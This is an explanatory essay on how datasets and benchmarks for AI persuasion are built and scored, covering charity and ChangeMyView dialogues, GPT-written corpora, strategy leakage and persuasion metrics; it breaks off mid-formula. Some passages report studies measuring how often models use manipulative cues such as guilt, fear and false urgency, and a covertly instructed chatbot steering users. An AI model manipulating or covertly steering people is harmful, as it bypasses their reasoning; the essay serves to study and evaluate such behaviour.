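# How the design of datasets and benchmarks shapes what is known about AI persuasion and manipulation

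## What a persuasion benchmark measures and the terms it uses

A persuasion benchmark is a repeatable test of how well a language model, a program that generates text, can change what someone believes or does. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have had models argue for vaccines, for and against political candidates, and for charitable donations. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed these experiments and found that the models often persuade about as well as people do, and sometimes better. Developers now run their own tests. Google DeepMind reported results on manipulation in the model card for Gemini 3, a document it published about the model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods used.

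Findings like these are based on collections of persuasive dialogue, which researchers use to train and grade models, and on live tests in which a model tries to change someone's mind. The designers of both must decide who writes the dialogue, what the writers know at the time, who plays the person being persuaded, and what counts as success. These decisions can change the results considerably.

### One conversation, taken apart

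Two friends have a free day in a foreign city. Ruth wants to see the famous cathedral. Dan wants her to come with him to a quiet monastery outside town.

Dan is the persuader and Ruth is the persuadee. The scenario is the background they both know: the free day, the two sites, and Dan's hope of visiting the monastery. Dan's persuasion strategies are the kinds of appeal he plans to make. He might stress that the monastery has no crowds, point out that it costs nothing, or tell her about his own visit last year. Ruth's mental state, in this literature, means her private beliefs and desires about the matter at hand. She believes that famous places are famous for a reason and that the monastery is a long bus ride away. She wants to come home with something to tell her mother about.

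An action depends on both beliefs and desires, so changing either can prevent it. *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) illustrates this with an example from psychology. Someone will go to the post office only if she believes it is open and has something to post, so telling her it is closed, or taking away her need to send a letter, is enough to stop her. Dan could therefore put Ruth off the cathedral by changing one belief or desire. Persuading her to visit the monastery is harder, because she has to believe the trip is manageable and also expect it to give her something she wants.

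Dan cannot see any of this. Both of them know the scenario, but beyond that Dan knows his own strategies and Ruth knows her own mind. If he starts by saying that entry is free and she has plenty of money, he has wasted his turn. So he asks what draws her to the cathedral and works out from her answer what she believes and wants. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

Human persuaders often question the people they are trying to persuade. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues paired online workers and asked one in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to a children's charity. The persuaders received tips on strategies, with example sentences. The persuadees knew only that the conversation would concern a charity. Three of the ten strategies the researchers identified involve asking questions, such as whether the other person has children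 or has given to charity before. By the researchers' counts, these questions make up about a fifth of the strategic sentences in the dialogues they labelled.

Zhang and Zhou go further and write that the persuader *must* infer the persuadee's mental state, which is too strong as a general claim. Dan could praise the monastery's gardens to every tourist he meets and win some of them over without inferring anyone's mental state. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses persuasion to test whether a model can plan around another party's beliefs and desires. It relies on a weaker claim from developmental psychology, that successful persuasion is often sensitive to the target's mental state. A later paper is titled *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). A high persuasion score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has worked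 out what anyone thinks. Theory of mind becomes necessary when success depends on facts about a particular listener that the persuader can learn only from her.

Zhang and Zhou call a dialogue "double-blind" when the persuader cannot see the persuadee's mental state and the persuadee cannot see the persuader's strategies. The term means something different in medicine, where neither the patients in a trial nor the staff who treat them know who received the drug and who received the placebo, so that expectations cannot affect the outcome. Ruth and Dan cannot see each other's private information, but Ruth knows that Dan is trying to persuade her, and an experimenter may still give the finished dialogue to a judge who sees everything. The double-blind condition makes the conversation more lifelike but does not guard against a biased score. When the condition fails, Ruth may ask about avoiding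 the crowds before Dan has mentioned them. This is strategy leakage, a fault of datasets in which one author writes both sides.

### The four parts of a test

Every persuasion test needs a source of dialogues or topics, a persuader, a persuadee, and a score. People or models can supply any of them.

A persuasion benchmark may draw on real conversations, model-written scenarios, or a list of debatable claims. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) took most of its topics from an existing set of debate claims, such as "Social media are making people stupid." In one arm of the study, participants could bring a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one.

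The persuader is usually the model under test, although many datasets record human persuaders for models to learn from. The persuadee may be a paid participant or a simulated persuadee, which is a language model instructed to play the part.

Benchmarks differ most in how they score persuasion. A researcher can ask the persuadee what she believes before and after the dialogue, observe what she does with her money, or give the dialogue to a model judge, a language model that decides how persuasive the persuader was or whether the attempt worked. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational persuasion, lists tests that count the payments a model obtains, tests that count the games it wins, and one that relies on a simulated persuadee's report of how far it now agrees. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against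 it, the poster awards a badge to any reply that changes their view. *Change My View?* (2026) treats the badge as a conservative measure, since a yes-or-no verdict from one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts.

The parts combine in very different ways:

| Test | Source | Persuader | Persuadee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Appeal for one charity | Person | Person | Size of donation |
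| ChangeMyView threads | Opinions that users post | Person | Author of the post | Badge from the author |
| Moore and colleagues, human study | Debate claims or personal decisions | GPT-5 | Person | Change on a 0–100 belief scale |
| Zhang and Zhou, live test | Scenarios with generated mental states | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Ratings from a GPT model |

In the last row, GPT models supply everything from the persuadee's mental state to the verdict. Such a test is easy to run thousands of times, but whether it measures persuasion depends on the definition. Noels and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, and their survey includes only studies that report outcomes in humans. By that standard, the test in the last row measures how one model responds to another, and applying its results to people requires further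 argument.

### The persuasion delta

Where the score is a change in stated belief, researchers need a way to add up results from persuaders who argue for a claim and persuaders who argue against one. Moore and colleagues ask each participant how much she agrees with a claim, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, and compute:

persuasion delta = (belief after − belief before) × *s*

Here *s* is 1 if the persuader supports the claim and −1 if the persuader opposes it. Suppose a participant rates her agreement with the social media claim at 70, talks to a persuader who opposes it, and then rates her agreement at 58. The delta is (58 − 70) × (−1) = +12. Without *s* the result would be −12 and would cancel out an equally successful conversation in which a supporting persuader raised someone's belief by 12. A negative delta means the participant moved away from the persuader's side.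 *Tailored Truths* (2025) applies the same sign rule to a shorter agreement scale. The ChangeMyView badge is also called a "delta", but it is a yes-or-no award unrelated to this formula.

Moore and colleagues choose *s* based on the participant's first answer. If the answer is 50 or below, the persuader supports the claim, and if it is above 50, the persuader opposes it. This rule matters because it means the persuader always argues against the participant's leaning, if she has one, and always has at least 50 points of room to move her.

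It also means that noise looks like persuasion. If a participant starts at 70, loses interest, and places the slider at random the second time, her second answer will average 50. Her delta will then average +20, which is larger than the genuine change in the example above, even though nobody has persuaded her. Milder carelessness shifts the delta in the same direction, because an answer far from the middle has more room to drift back than outwards.

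A control group accounts for this noise. Some participants rated one claim but chatted about an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Their ratings contain the same noise, but no relevant argument influenced them. GPT-5 produced significantly larger deltas than the control conversations on standard topics, on personal topics and in spoken conversation. The claim of persuasion depends on this comparison, because a raw delta without a control is weak evidence.

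Even a sound delta is only one way to summarise a conversation's effect. The participant who went from 70 to 58 still agrees with the claim. Akbulut and colleagues, who also use a 0–100 scale, count a "flip" only when someone crosses the midpoint to the persuader's side, so they would not count this change as one. They also record whether participants sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment, since a person can move a slider without being willing to act.

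Which of two persuaders looks more effective can depend on whether a benchmark reports how far readers moved on average or how often they moved in the intended direction. In *Tailored Truths*, arguments by human writers moved readers further on average than a model's arguments did (0.833 points against 0.721), but the model's arguments more often moved readers at least slightly in the intended direction. The difference in averages may well be due to chance, since the margin of error on the model's average was ±0.457.

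### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

The delta does not measure how the persuader got the result. Dan might tell Ruth, truthfully, that the queue at the cathedral takes two hours and that the monastery has the frescoes she was reading about. He might tell her, falsely, that the cathedral is closed. Or he might say that she ruins every trip by insisting on her own plans, to make her feel guilty. If she ends up equally keen on the monastery in each case, all three conversations get the same score.

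Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader is open about their goal and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom they cite, describes the result as a "faulty mental state". They classify deception as manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. They do not count coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, or nudging, which changes how the options are presented, as manipulation.

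*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on some of the same philosophers but defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions. It contrasts this with persuasion, which means arguing openly for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. Akbulut and colleagues instead treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so a figure for "persuasion" may include manipulation in one paper and exclude it in another. The definitions share the idea of influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person rather than by giving reasons that the person can weigh.

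Definitions of persuasion and manipulation differ in how they treat hidden motives. Suppose a lonely user asks a chatbot for comfort, and the company behind it has instructed the model, without telling her, to steer users towards seeing their friends. The model gives her only true and relevant reasons, and she calls a friend. This is not rational persuasion as Akbulut and colleagues define it, because the goal was not transparent, but it is also hard to call it manipulation, since nothing bypassed her reasoning. Shen and colleagues would count the hidden aim as one mark of manipulation but judge separately whether the influence was wrong, which allows for covert influence that does some good. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to, so the ban would not cover this chatbot.

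### Trying and succeeding

Researchers separate propensity, how often a model attempts persuasion or uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, how much its influence changes beliefs or behaviour. They do so because frequent manipulation is not necessarily effective. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. They measure efficacy by comparing people who talked to the model with people who read static information cards. They deliberately call this "persuasive" efficacy because, when a participant changes her mind after a conversation that mixed honest and manipulative arguments, the change alone cannot show which kind caused it.

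Neither measure can substitute for the other. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies on public policy when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. Propensity also depends heavily on the instructions, so a propensity figure means little without the prompt that produced it.

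When a new model scores higher on a persuasion benchmark than the last one, it may be better at persuading people, or the rise may come from the test's design. Moore and colleagues, for example, tested a naive persuader on two simulated persuadees. An ordinary language model playing the persuadee moved slightly towards the persuader (+0.076), while a simulator that explicitly tracks its beliefs moved slightly away (−0.069). The choice of simulator also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders.

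## Dialogues collected from people

In a dialogue between two people, the persuadee has her own private thoughts, so researchers do not have to invent them, and the persuader learns only what she chooses to type. Two collections of such dialogues predate ChatGPT: PersuasionForGood, the charity dialogues that Wang and colleagues gathered, and an archive of arguments from ChangeMyView. Researchers still use them, and *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses both.

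### The charity task

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,285 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker first answered 62 questions about personality, moral concerns, values and style of decision-making. The researchers then assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random, and the two workers in each pair typed at least ten turns apiece, producing 1,017 dialogues. Afterwards, both workers privately entered an amount to donate to the charity Save the Children, up to their full payment for the task.

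Only the persuaders saw the tips on strategy, so the two roles had different information by design. A persuadee can guess that a fundraiser will mention suffering children, but she cannot answer an appeal that her partner has planned but not yet made.

Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) donated. That figure does not measure persuasion, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of workers who were only asked for money. The persuaders could also donate, and 42% did, although nobody was assigned to persuade them. This gives only a rough hint of how many people would donate without the conversation, because the persuaders had just spent ten turns making the case for the charity.

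The study setting also affects what people say. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reprints a dialogue in which the persuader explains that the researchers want people to give up part of their study payment, and guesses that the next screen will ask how much. Both workers know they are in a study and that the money is a small sum they have just earned. A strategy that works on them might not work on a voter or a patient, and the corpus contains no other request for comparison.

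### Promises and payments

Success in PersuasionForGood can be measured by what the persuadee says in the chat, where she may agree to donate and name a sum, or by the donation she enters after the chat ends.

Promised and actual donations often differ. Of the 236 persuadees in Wang and colleagues' study who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised, and 7 gave more. The paper reports the 88 as 43%, which implies a base of about 205 people, but 88 of 236 is 37%. On either figure, more than a third of those who agreed to donate gave nothing. Agreeing is an easy way to end a conversation with someone who keeps asking, and it doesn't commit any money until the private text box appears.

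The text box is slightly weaker evidence of a donation than a bank record, because workers entered their "intended" donation, which Wang and colleagues later call the actual one. It is still the better measure because the workers expected to lose the money.

Labels that record what people did, such as whether they donated, are rare because researchers have to plan for them before the conversations start. The study needs a real stake, a way to collect it, and a private moment for participants to decide. An annotator can add "agreed to donate" to a transcript years later, but nobody can then find out whether the speaker would have paid. Simulated persuadees have no money to lose, so their dialogues can only show whether they agreed to donate.

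Actual donations are a better label for success than promises to donate, but researchers do not always use them when they are available. Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, note that the dataset includes the donations but count a dialogue as successful if the persuadee agreed to donate. By that rule, the 88 people who promised to donate and then gave nothing count as successes.

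Analyses of how much people donated need more caution than analyses of whether they donated. Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35, while *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026), a reanalysis of the same 1,017 dialogues, gives an average of $2.17. Even the lower figure is odd, because the two workers in the 2019 paper's sample dialogue treat $0.30 as the full reward. Both papers report that 545 persuadees donated.

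### Badges on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a forum where people invite others to change their views, and no one is paid to take part. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of its discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Whoever opens a discussion must state an opinion and the reasons for it in at least 500 characters, and must accept that they may be wrong. A poster who awards a reply a badge for changing their view must also explain how it did so.

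A challenger therefore starts out knowing more about the poster than Dan knew about Ruth, because the poster has already written down part of her mental state. Whatever the poster left out remains hidden, as do the challenger's plans.

The badge goes to a particular reply, so the corpus offers something that PersuasionForGood cannot: several attempts to change the same person's mind on the same question, some successful and some not. Tan and colleagues turned these into matched pairs. For each line of argument that won a badge, they searched the same discussion for the unsuccessful one whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured similarity as

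similarity(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

where *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out common words such as "the". If one reply has 40 distinct words, the other has 50, and they share 15, the similarity is 15/75 = 0.2.

In one pair, two challengers replied to a poster who thought people should be free to drive at any speed that isn't reckless. The first asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how insurers would settle blame. The second asked the poster to imagine coming up behind a car doing 40 mph on a highway, and won the badge. Because both challengers were responding to the same poster and the same stated reasons, the poster's stubbornness cannot explain why only one succeeded.

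Winning and losing replies still differ in other ways. Winning replies tend to be longer, and picking the longer opening reply identifies the winner about 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore reran their analysis after cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The strongest signal remained. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the original post, which may mean that they brought in something the poster had not considered. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were also three times as likely to win a badge as the tenth. Tan and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim about any of these patterns.

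Matching does not correct for who chooses to post. Someone who is certain about abortion and does not want to discuss it will never appear in the corpus. The people who do appear have volunteered for an argument, on a subject they chose, in a place where admitting a change of mind earns respect. Even so, in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, about 70% of posters gave no badge. The other 30% is the rate at which a group of challengers gets at least one admission from a willing listener, not the rate at which individual arguments change minds. The rate among people who did not volunteer is probably lower, and different arguments may work on them.

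Self-selection also affects which replies count as failures. A reply may have earned no badge because it left the poster unmoved, because she stopped reading, or because another reply convinced her first. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by using only discussions in which the poster was still replying after at least three unsuccessful attempts. Challengers also choose which opinions to dispute. Frequent challengers did not become more successful with experience, and Tan and colleagues suggest that they may have moved on to harder opinions. A ranking of challengers by badges therefore partly reflects those choices.

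These exchanges are also short. A challenger who had replied five times to the same poster had almost no chance of earning a badge, so the corpus provides little evidence about persuasion that builds up over a long conversation.

### A sales corpus with no recorded calls

Charity chats and forum debates are quite different from the work that companies want models to do. *AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents TeleSalesCorpus as the first telemarketing dataset "grounded" in real sales conversations, although all 2,000 released dialogues are generated.

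Three software agents produce each call. One plays a customer with a set persona, and another plays the seller. The third, a dialogue manager, decides what stage the call has reached and corrects the seller if the seller has misjudged the stage. The manager then picks a fitting example from a library of examples from real calls and gives it to the seller as a guide for the next line. A language model wrote the business scenarios.

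The real calls therefore mainly shape the seller's side. The customer is simulated, and a persuasion test needs that customer to resist as a real one would. Zhang and colleagues also train at larger scale on more than 8,000 recorded sales dialogues, but that set is proprietary, so outsiders cannot compare the generated calls with the recorded ones.

GPT-4 rates each turn from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including factual correctness, completeness and adherence to guidelines. The scores don't depend on whether a sale is made. In a separate blind test, 30 sales professionals played the part of clients and preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 88.5% of comparisons. They are good judges of sales technique, but they were not deciding whether to buy anything. TeleSalesCorpus may well be useful for training a model to follow a sales script, but it provides weaker evidence about persuasion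 than the charity chats, where someone had thirty cents at stake.

### Strategies labelled afterwards

Four research assistants labelled 300 of the PersuasionForGood dialogues sentence by sentence so that researchers could study which appeals work. They used ten strategies that Wang and colleagues had drawn up from theories of persuasion and a first look at ten conversations. The assistants agreed well in trial rounds, scoring above 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But many sentences fit more than one label. "Even five cents can help save children's life" could be a logical appeal or the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request and works up.

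Software also had trouble assigning the labels. Chen and colleagues' main idea was that strategies follow one another in patterns, as parts of speech do in a sentence, so they added a component that learns which label tends to come next. It did not improve their model's recognition of strategies. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also handled the conversation's structure no better than the older networks they compared it with. These negative results are sometimes misremembered as a failure to predict who would donate. The model was trained to predict success as a side task, but they report no score for it.

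Their scores averaged accuracy over all the strategies, rare and common alike, on a scale up to 100. A model that read each of the persuader's sentences in isolation scored 63.3, and the best model with access to the whole conversation scored 65.5. Chen and colleagues blame the shortage of labelled data and the loose order in which people make appeals. Their model also did poorly on dialogues in which the persuadee first refused and later agreed, the kind that persuasion researchers would most like to understand. The networks are long out of date, but their training labels came from the same 300 dialogues.

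Petrova and colleagues got around the shortage by having three current language models label all 10,600 persuader turns with a finer scheme of 41 strategies. But the meaning of the labels remained unsettled even at this scale, as all three models chose the same strategy for only 34% of turns. One model found attempts to induce guilt in 104 dialogues and the other two in about 35 each, but only 16 dialogues received that label from all three.

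A larger problem, which perfect labels would not solve, is that the persuaders chose their own strategies while listening to the persuadee. Wang and colleagues found that one of their ten strategies, "donation information", was associated with a higher chance of donating. A persuader using this strategy tells the persuadee how the donation works, for example that it comes out of her task payment. Wang and colleagues suggest that clear instructions make giving easier. Another possible explanation they offer is that people who already want to give ask how to do it. In their sample dialogue, the persuadee asks whether the money comes out of the workers' reward, and the persuader's answer, yes, is labeled "donation information".

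A hypothetical example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose that 100 persuadees arrive willing to give and 100 arrive reluctant, and that 80% of the willing and 20% of the reluctant will donate regardless of what the persuader says. The information therefore has no effect on anyone, but the willing ask about it more, so 70 of them hear it, compared with 30 of the reluctant.

| | Heard how to donate | Did not hear |
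|---|---|---|
| Willing | 56 of 70 donated | 24 of 30 donated |
| Reluctant | 6 of 30 donated | 14 of 70 donated |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 donated | 38 of 100 donated |

Within each row of similar people, the information makes no difference to donations. But a researcher who has only the transcripts sees the bottom row, where the information seems to raise donations by 24 percentage points.

The result may instead be due to chance. If none of the ten strategies had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time, and Wang and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing.

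Petrova and colleagues did correct for it, and still found two differences. Persuadees donated in 33% of the dialogues where the persuader tried to induce guilt and in 56% of the rest. They donated in 72% of the dialogues where the persuader offered something in return, such as matching the gift, and in 52% of the rest. Guilt may well put people off, but persuaders may also turn to it because the persuadee is already saying no. Similarly, they may make an offer after the persuadee has agreed to donate. The example of a matching offer that Petrova and colleagues print begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which reads like a reply to someone who has just said yes. They acknowledge that the donation decision may have influenced the persuader's strategy in both cases. The link with guilt remains when they adjust for the persuadee's mood and interest, but they measured both during the conversation,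 after the persuader had begun to influence them.

Taken together, the broad types of strategy that persuaders used only weakly predict who donated. A statistical model based only on which types each persuader used would rank a donor above a non-donor 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Randomly assigning people to be persuader or persuadee keeps the persuader's strategies independent of the persuadee's character only in the opening message. Wang and colleagues write that random assignment helps to remove any correlation between the two, but by the fifth turn the persuader has read four replies and adapted to them. To find out whether donation information works, researchers would have to tell a random half of the persuaders to provide it, whether or not anyone asks, and the other half to leave it out. Wang and colleagues gave their persuaders a set of tips and let them choose which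 strategies to use.

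## Dialogues written by one author who knows both sides

The charity dialogues in PersuasionForGood cover a single request, and ChangeMyView covers whatever its users chose to argue about. Neither can supply examples of a situation like a father persuading his rebellious daughter to stop clashing with her classmates, and a researcher would struggle to recruit such a pair. *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why the researchers had GPT-4 write both sides of every conversation. Their dataset, DailyPersuasion, covers 35 areas of life, from fashion to philosophy, and has about 75 times as many dialogues as PersuasionForGood. Other researchers have since built tests from it, so any flaw in how GPT-4 wrote the person being persuaded has spread to those tests.

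### How GPT-4 wrote DailyPersuasion

When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for new scenarios, it repeatedly produced common topics such as fitness. They therefore chose 128 keywords by hand, had GPT-4 expand them to 580, and joined some in pairs, such as "cooking & stress relief". GPT-4 then turned the keywords into scenarios of up to four sentences, which had to include the persuadee's current position. In the cooking scenario, Mia notices that her roommate Alex is stressed from work and eats instant noodles every night to save money. She wants to persuade Alex that cooking is a cheap way to relieve stress. This step produced 13,000 scenarios. Annotators checked 100 of them and judged 81% to be reasonable by common sense.

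Next, GPT-4 wrote about 50 strategies for each scenario, each two to six words long. Mia's list includes "Budget-friendly recipes", "Patience training" and "Time management tips". The prompt included advice from the psychology of persuasion, such as predicting the other side's objections and preparing answers to them.

GPT-4 then received the scenario and the list of strategies and wrote the whole conversation in one go, as a story. Before each of the persuader's lines, it wrote a short analysis of the persuadee and named its chosen strategy. The persuadee's turns contain only her reply. Jin and colleagues generated up to six conversations per scenario, with about five turns each.

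Their paper reports 78,000 dialogues in the introduction but 76,000 in the statistics and the conclusion. Six conversations for each of 13,000 scenarios would make 78,000, so the larger figure may be the maximum and the smaller one the number they ended up with.

The persuadee's behavior is also affected by a rule in the prompt that a good persuadee "can guide the persuader to deliver excellent persuasive speech", and by a slot labelled "success_or_not", which seems to set the outcome before GPT-4 writes the first line. Most of the persuadees are eventually persuaded. *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, which uses DailyPersuasion to test a method for detecting persuasion inside a model, had GPT-4.1 write extra failed conversations because successes were so common.

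### Why a story seemed more natural

Jin and colleagues got more natural dialogues by asking GPT-4 for a story about a father and daughter than by having one copy play the father and another play the daughter. The role-played dialogues often sounded wrong. For example, a model told to be a rebellious daughter might answer that it was an AI assistant and did not have conflicts with people. Asking for a story largely fixed this. Annotators judged that 96% of the narrated dialogues were natural and followed the scenario, compared with 84% of the role-played ones. If they read 100 of each, a gap that size is unlikely to be chance.

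The two versions of the father and daughter's conversation that Jin and colleagues print suggest what the annotators were responding to. The role-playing daughter talks in long paragraphs, and the narrated one sounds much more like a teenager. But the role-playing daughter also volunteers reasons of her own, such as that her classmates' interests feel fake to her and that she doesn't want to be a pushover. The narrated daughter mostly asks short questions, such as whether ignoring the comments will make her look weak, and each leads neatly to her father's next piece of advice. The prompts for this pair contained no list of strategies that could explain this neatness, so it probably comes from an author who writes the question already knowing a good answer.

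An annotator who reads only the finished text has no reason to object to this. The conversation flows well if the persuader is ready for every worry the persuadee raises, so a check for naturalness may reward what makes the dialogue unrealistic. The annotator can judge whether the daughter sounds like a teenager, but not whether she knows only what a real daughter would know.

Automatic checks have the same weakness. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and Zhou had GPT-3.5 rate several datasets for logical coherence. DailyPersuasion scored 4.98, and the charity dialogues between real people scored 4.14. Real people miss each other's points and change the subject, which lowers their score. The dataset that Zhang and Zhou built to avoid the problem scored 4.97, so high coherence isn't itself a sign of a flaw. The rating can't be used to tell whether a persuadee has seen the persuader's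 plans.

Jin and colleagues also had ChatGPT check 600 pairs of strategies and replies, and 99.1% matched. The check tested whether the persuader carried out the plan, but not how the persuadee came to ask the question that the plan answers.

### Strategy leakage

Zhang and Zhou complain that persuadees in these dialogues practically tell the persuader which strategies to use. They make the point with examples and do not give a formula, but their complaint amounts to a condition on each of the persuadee's turns. Let *S* be the scenario, *M* the persuadee's mental state, *H* the conversation so far, *L* the persuader's list of strategies, and *u* the persuadee's next turn. There is no strategy leakage if, for every possible *u*,

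P(*u* | *S*, *M*, *H*, *L*) = P(*u* | *S*, *M*, *H*)

Once we know the scenario, what the persuadee thinks and what has been said, learning the persuader's list should not help us predict the persuadee's next turn. If Dan has already told Ruth that the monastery is quiet, his remark is part of *H* and she can respond to it. If he hasn't, she should be equally likely to bring up crowds whether or not "no crowds" is on his list. Zhang and Zhou give nearly the same case in the later version of their paper, where the persuader's unspoken plan is to "avoid tourist areas".

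The condition only works if someone decides the persuadee's mental state without looking at the list of strategies. DailyPersuasion's scenarios include her position, but GPT-4 makes up most of her beliefs and desires as it writes, with access to the strategies. It could invent a persuadee who hates queues because the list contains a good answer to complaints about queues. The equation would still hold, because her complaint would follow from her mental state, but the list would have shaped that mental state.

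The leak can happen because a language model writes text piece by piece, and everything earlier in the prompt or the output can influence the next piece. In one of the printed dialogues, David wants his colleague Emily to plan a project before they start work on it. GPT-4 first writes David's private reasoning: Emily is still sceptical, so he will suggest a trial run. Then it writes David's line. When it writes Emily's answer, the earlier text includes that reasoning and David's whole list of strategies.

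A single author could in principle keep Emily ignorant, as a good novelist would. But GPT-4 was not instructed to do this, and the rule that a persuadee should guide the persuader encouraged the opposite. Jin and colleagues compared narration with role-play but did not test narration without that rule, so their results cannot show how much of any leakage comes from having one author and how much from the wording of the prompt.

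In the first version, Zhang and Zhou's main example is a conversation about where to invest. The persuadee favours a new shopping mall, and the persuader favours residential areas. When the persuadee explains her view, she mentions the city's growth, which is one of the persuader's arguments for residential areas. She also talks about "investment in the long run", and the persuader's list contains "long-term investment". Zhang and Zhou report that this continues throughout the conversation, and that each of her questions corresponds to a strategy for the persuader to use next. She never gives a reason for preferring the mall.

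So the persuadee makes the persuader's case for him and then prompts him for the next part. The individual phrases are weak evidence of leakage, because any investor might talk about growth or the long run, and a growing city needs shops as well as homes. Her silence about the mall is stranger, because someone who wanted to invest in it would surely say something in its favour. But even this does not prove leakage, since an overly agreeable simulated persuadee might have the same fault without ever seeing a list.

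### Objections that would have come up anyway

An objection and a strategy can match because both follow from the scenario. Mia opens by telling Alex that cooking together would be cheaper than instant meals and a fun way to unwind. Alex replies that cooking seems expensive and takes a lot of time. These objections match two strategies on Mia's list, "Budget-friendly recipes" and "Time management tips". In the scenario, Alex is trying to save money, and Mia has just brought up the price, which is enough to explain the objection about expense. The scenario does not mention time, so that match is more suspicious, although many people who live on instant noodles would raise the same objection.

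Long lists make matches easy to find. Suppose each of 50 strategies has a 5% chance of fitting a given objection, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

The true figure could be higher, because GPT-4 had been advised to anticipate objections when it wrote the list. The persuader also chooses whichever strategy best answers what the persuadee has just said, so we would expect any competent persuader to follow an objection with a fitting strategy. In leakage, the list influences the objection instead, but a single transcript can look the same in both cases.

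An experiment could separate them by changing only the list. A researcher would write down Alex's mental state, fix Mia's opening line, and have the model write Alex's reply 200 times with the original list. She would then replace "Time management tips" with another plausible strategy, such as "Praise home-cooked flavour", and generate 200 more replies. Someone who doesn't know which list was used for each reply would mark the replies that mention time.

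Suppose 120 of 200 replies mention time when the strategy is on the list, and 90 of 200 do when it isn't. The scenario and Alex's character would account for a rate of 45%, and the other 15 percentage points would be leakage. If the two rates were about the same, there would be no sign of leakage from that strategy, however well the objections matched it. Repeating the experiment across many scenarios would give an average, and repeating it without the rule about guiding the persuader would show how much that rule matters.

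An easier check would use existing dialogues. A researcher could have the same model write a second list of strategies for the same scenario, then compare the persuadee's first reply with both the original list and the new one, which the dialogue's author never saw. Without leakage, the two lists should match her reply about equally often, because both come from the same scenario. More matches with the original list would suggest leakage. The comparison should leave out anything resembling the persuader's opening line, and it should stop at the first reply because later replies respond to strategies the persuader has already used.

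It is hard to know how common leakage is without a comparison of this kind. Zhang and Zhou later had GPT-3.5 look for leakage directly, and it flagged many more of DailyPersuasion's dialogues than of the charity dialogues. Some of its flags must be false alarms, because it flagged a few charity dialogues even though those persuadees could not see the persuader's plans.

### PersuGPT and its simulated user

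Jin and colleagues used DailyPersuasion to train a persuader, PersuGPT, from Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA-2. They trained it to list strategies for a scenario and then, at each turn, to infer what the persuadee wants, pick a strategy and reply. Its input includes the persuadee's lines. If those lines contain cues to what the persuadee thinks, PersuGPT is trained to respond to such cues and may get too little training in drawing out what a reserved person thinks.

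For the second stage of training, Jin and colleagues built a simulated persuadee, which they call a user model. It is another copy of LLaMA-2, trained to produce the persuadee's lines in DailyPersuasion from the scenario and the conversation so far. The user model never sees a list of strategies, so it cannot react to one. But it learned from lines whose author could see the list, and it reproduces them on average over the lists that usually go with a scenario:

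P(*u* | *S*, *H*) = Σ<sub>*L*</sub> P(*u* | *S*, *H*, *L*) × P(*L* | *S*, *H*)

Suppose GPT-4's lists of strategies for selling home security systems nearly always include one about cost, and this makes the persuadees it writes ask about cost more often. The user model will learn to ask about cost just as often, and PersuGPT, which learned from the same lists, will usually have an answer ready. The persuadee's questions would then still suit the persuader's plans, even though no information passes between the two models.

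PersuGPT then practises on the user model. At a given point in a conversation, it proposes two replies, and the two models play out what might follow each one. GPT-4 compares the two continuations as they get longer. The reward for the first reply is

*R* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* × *I<sub>j</sub>*

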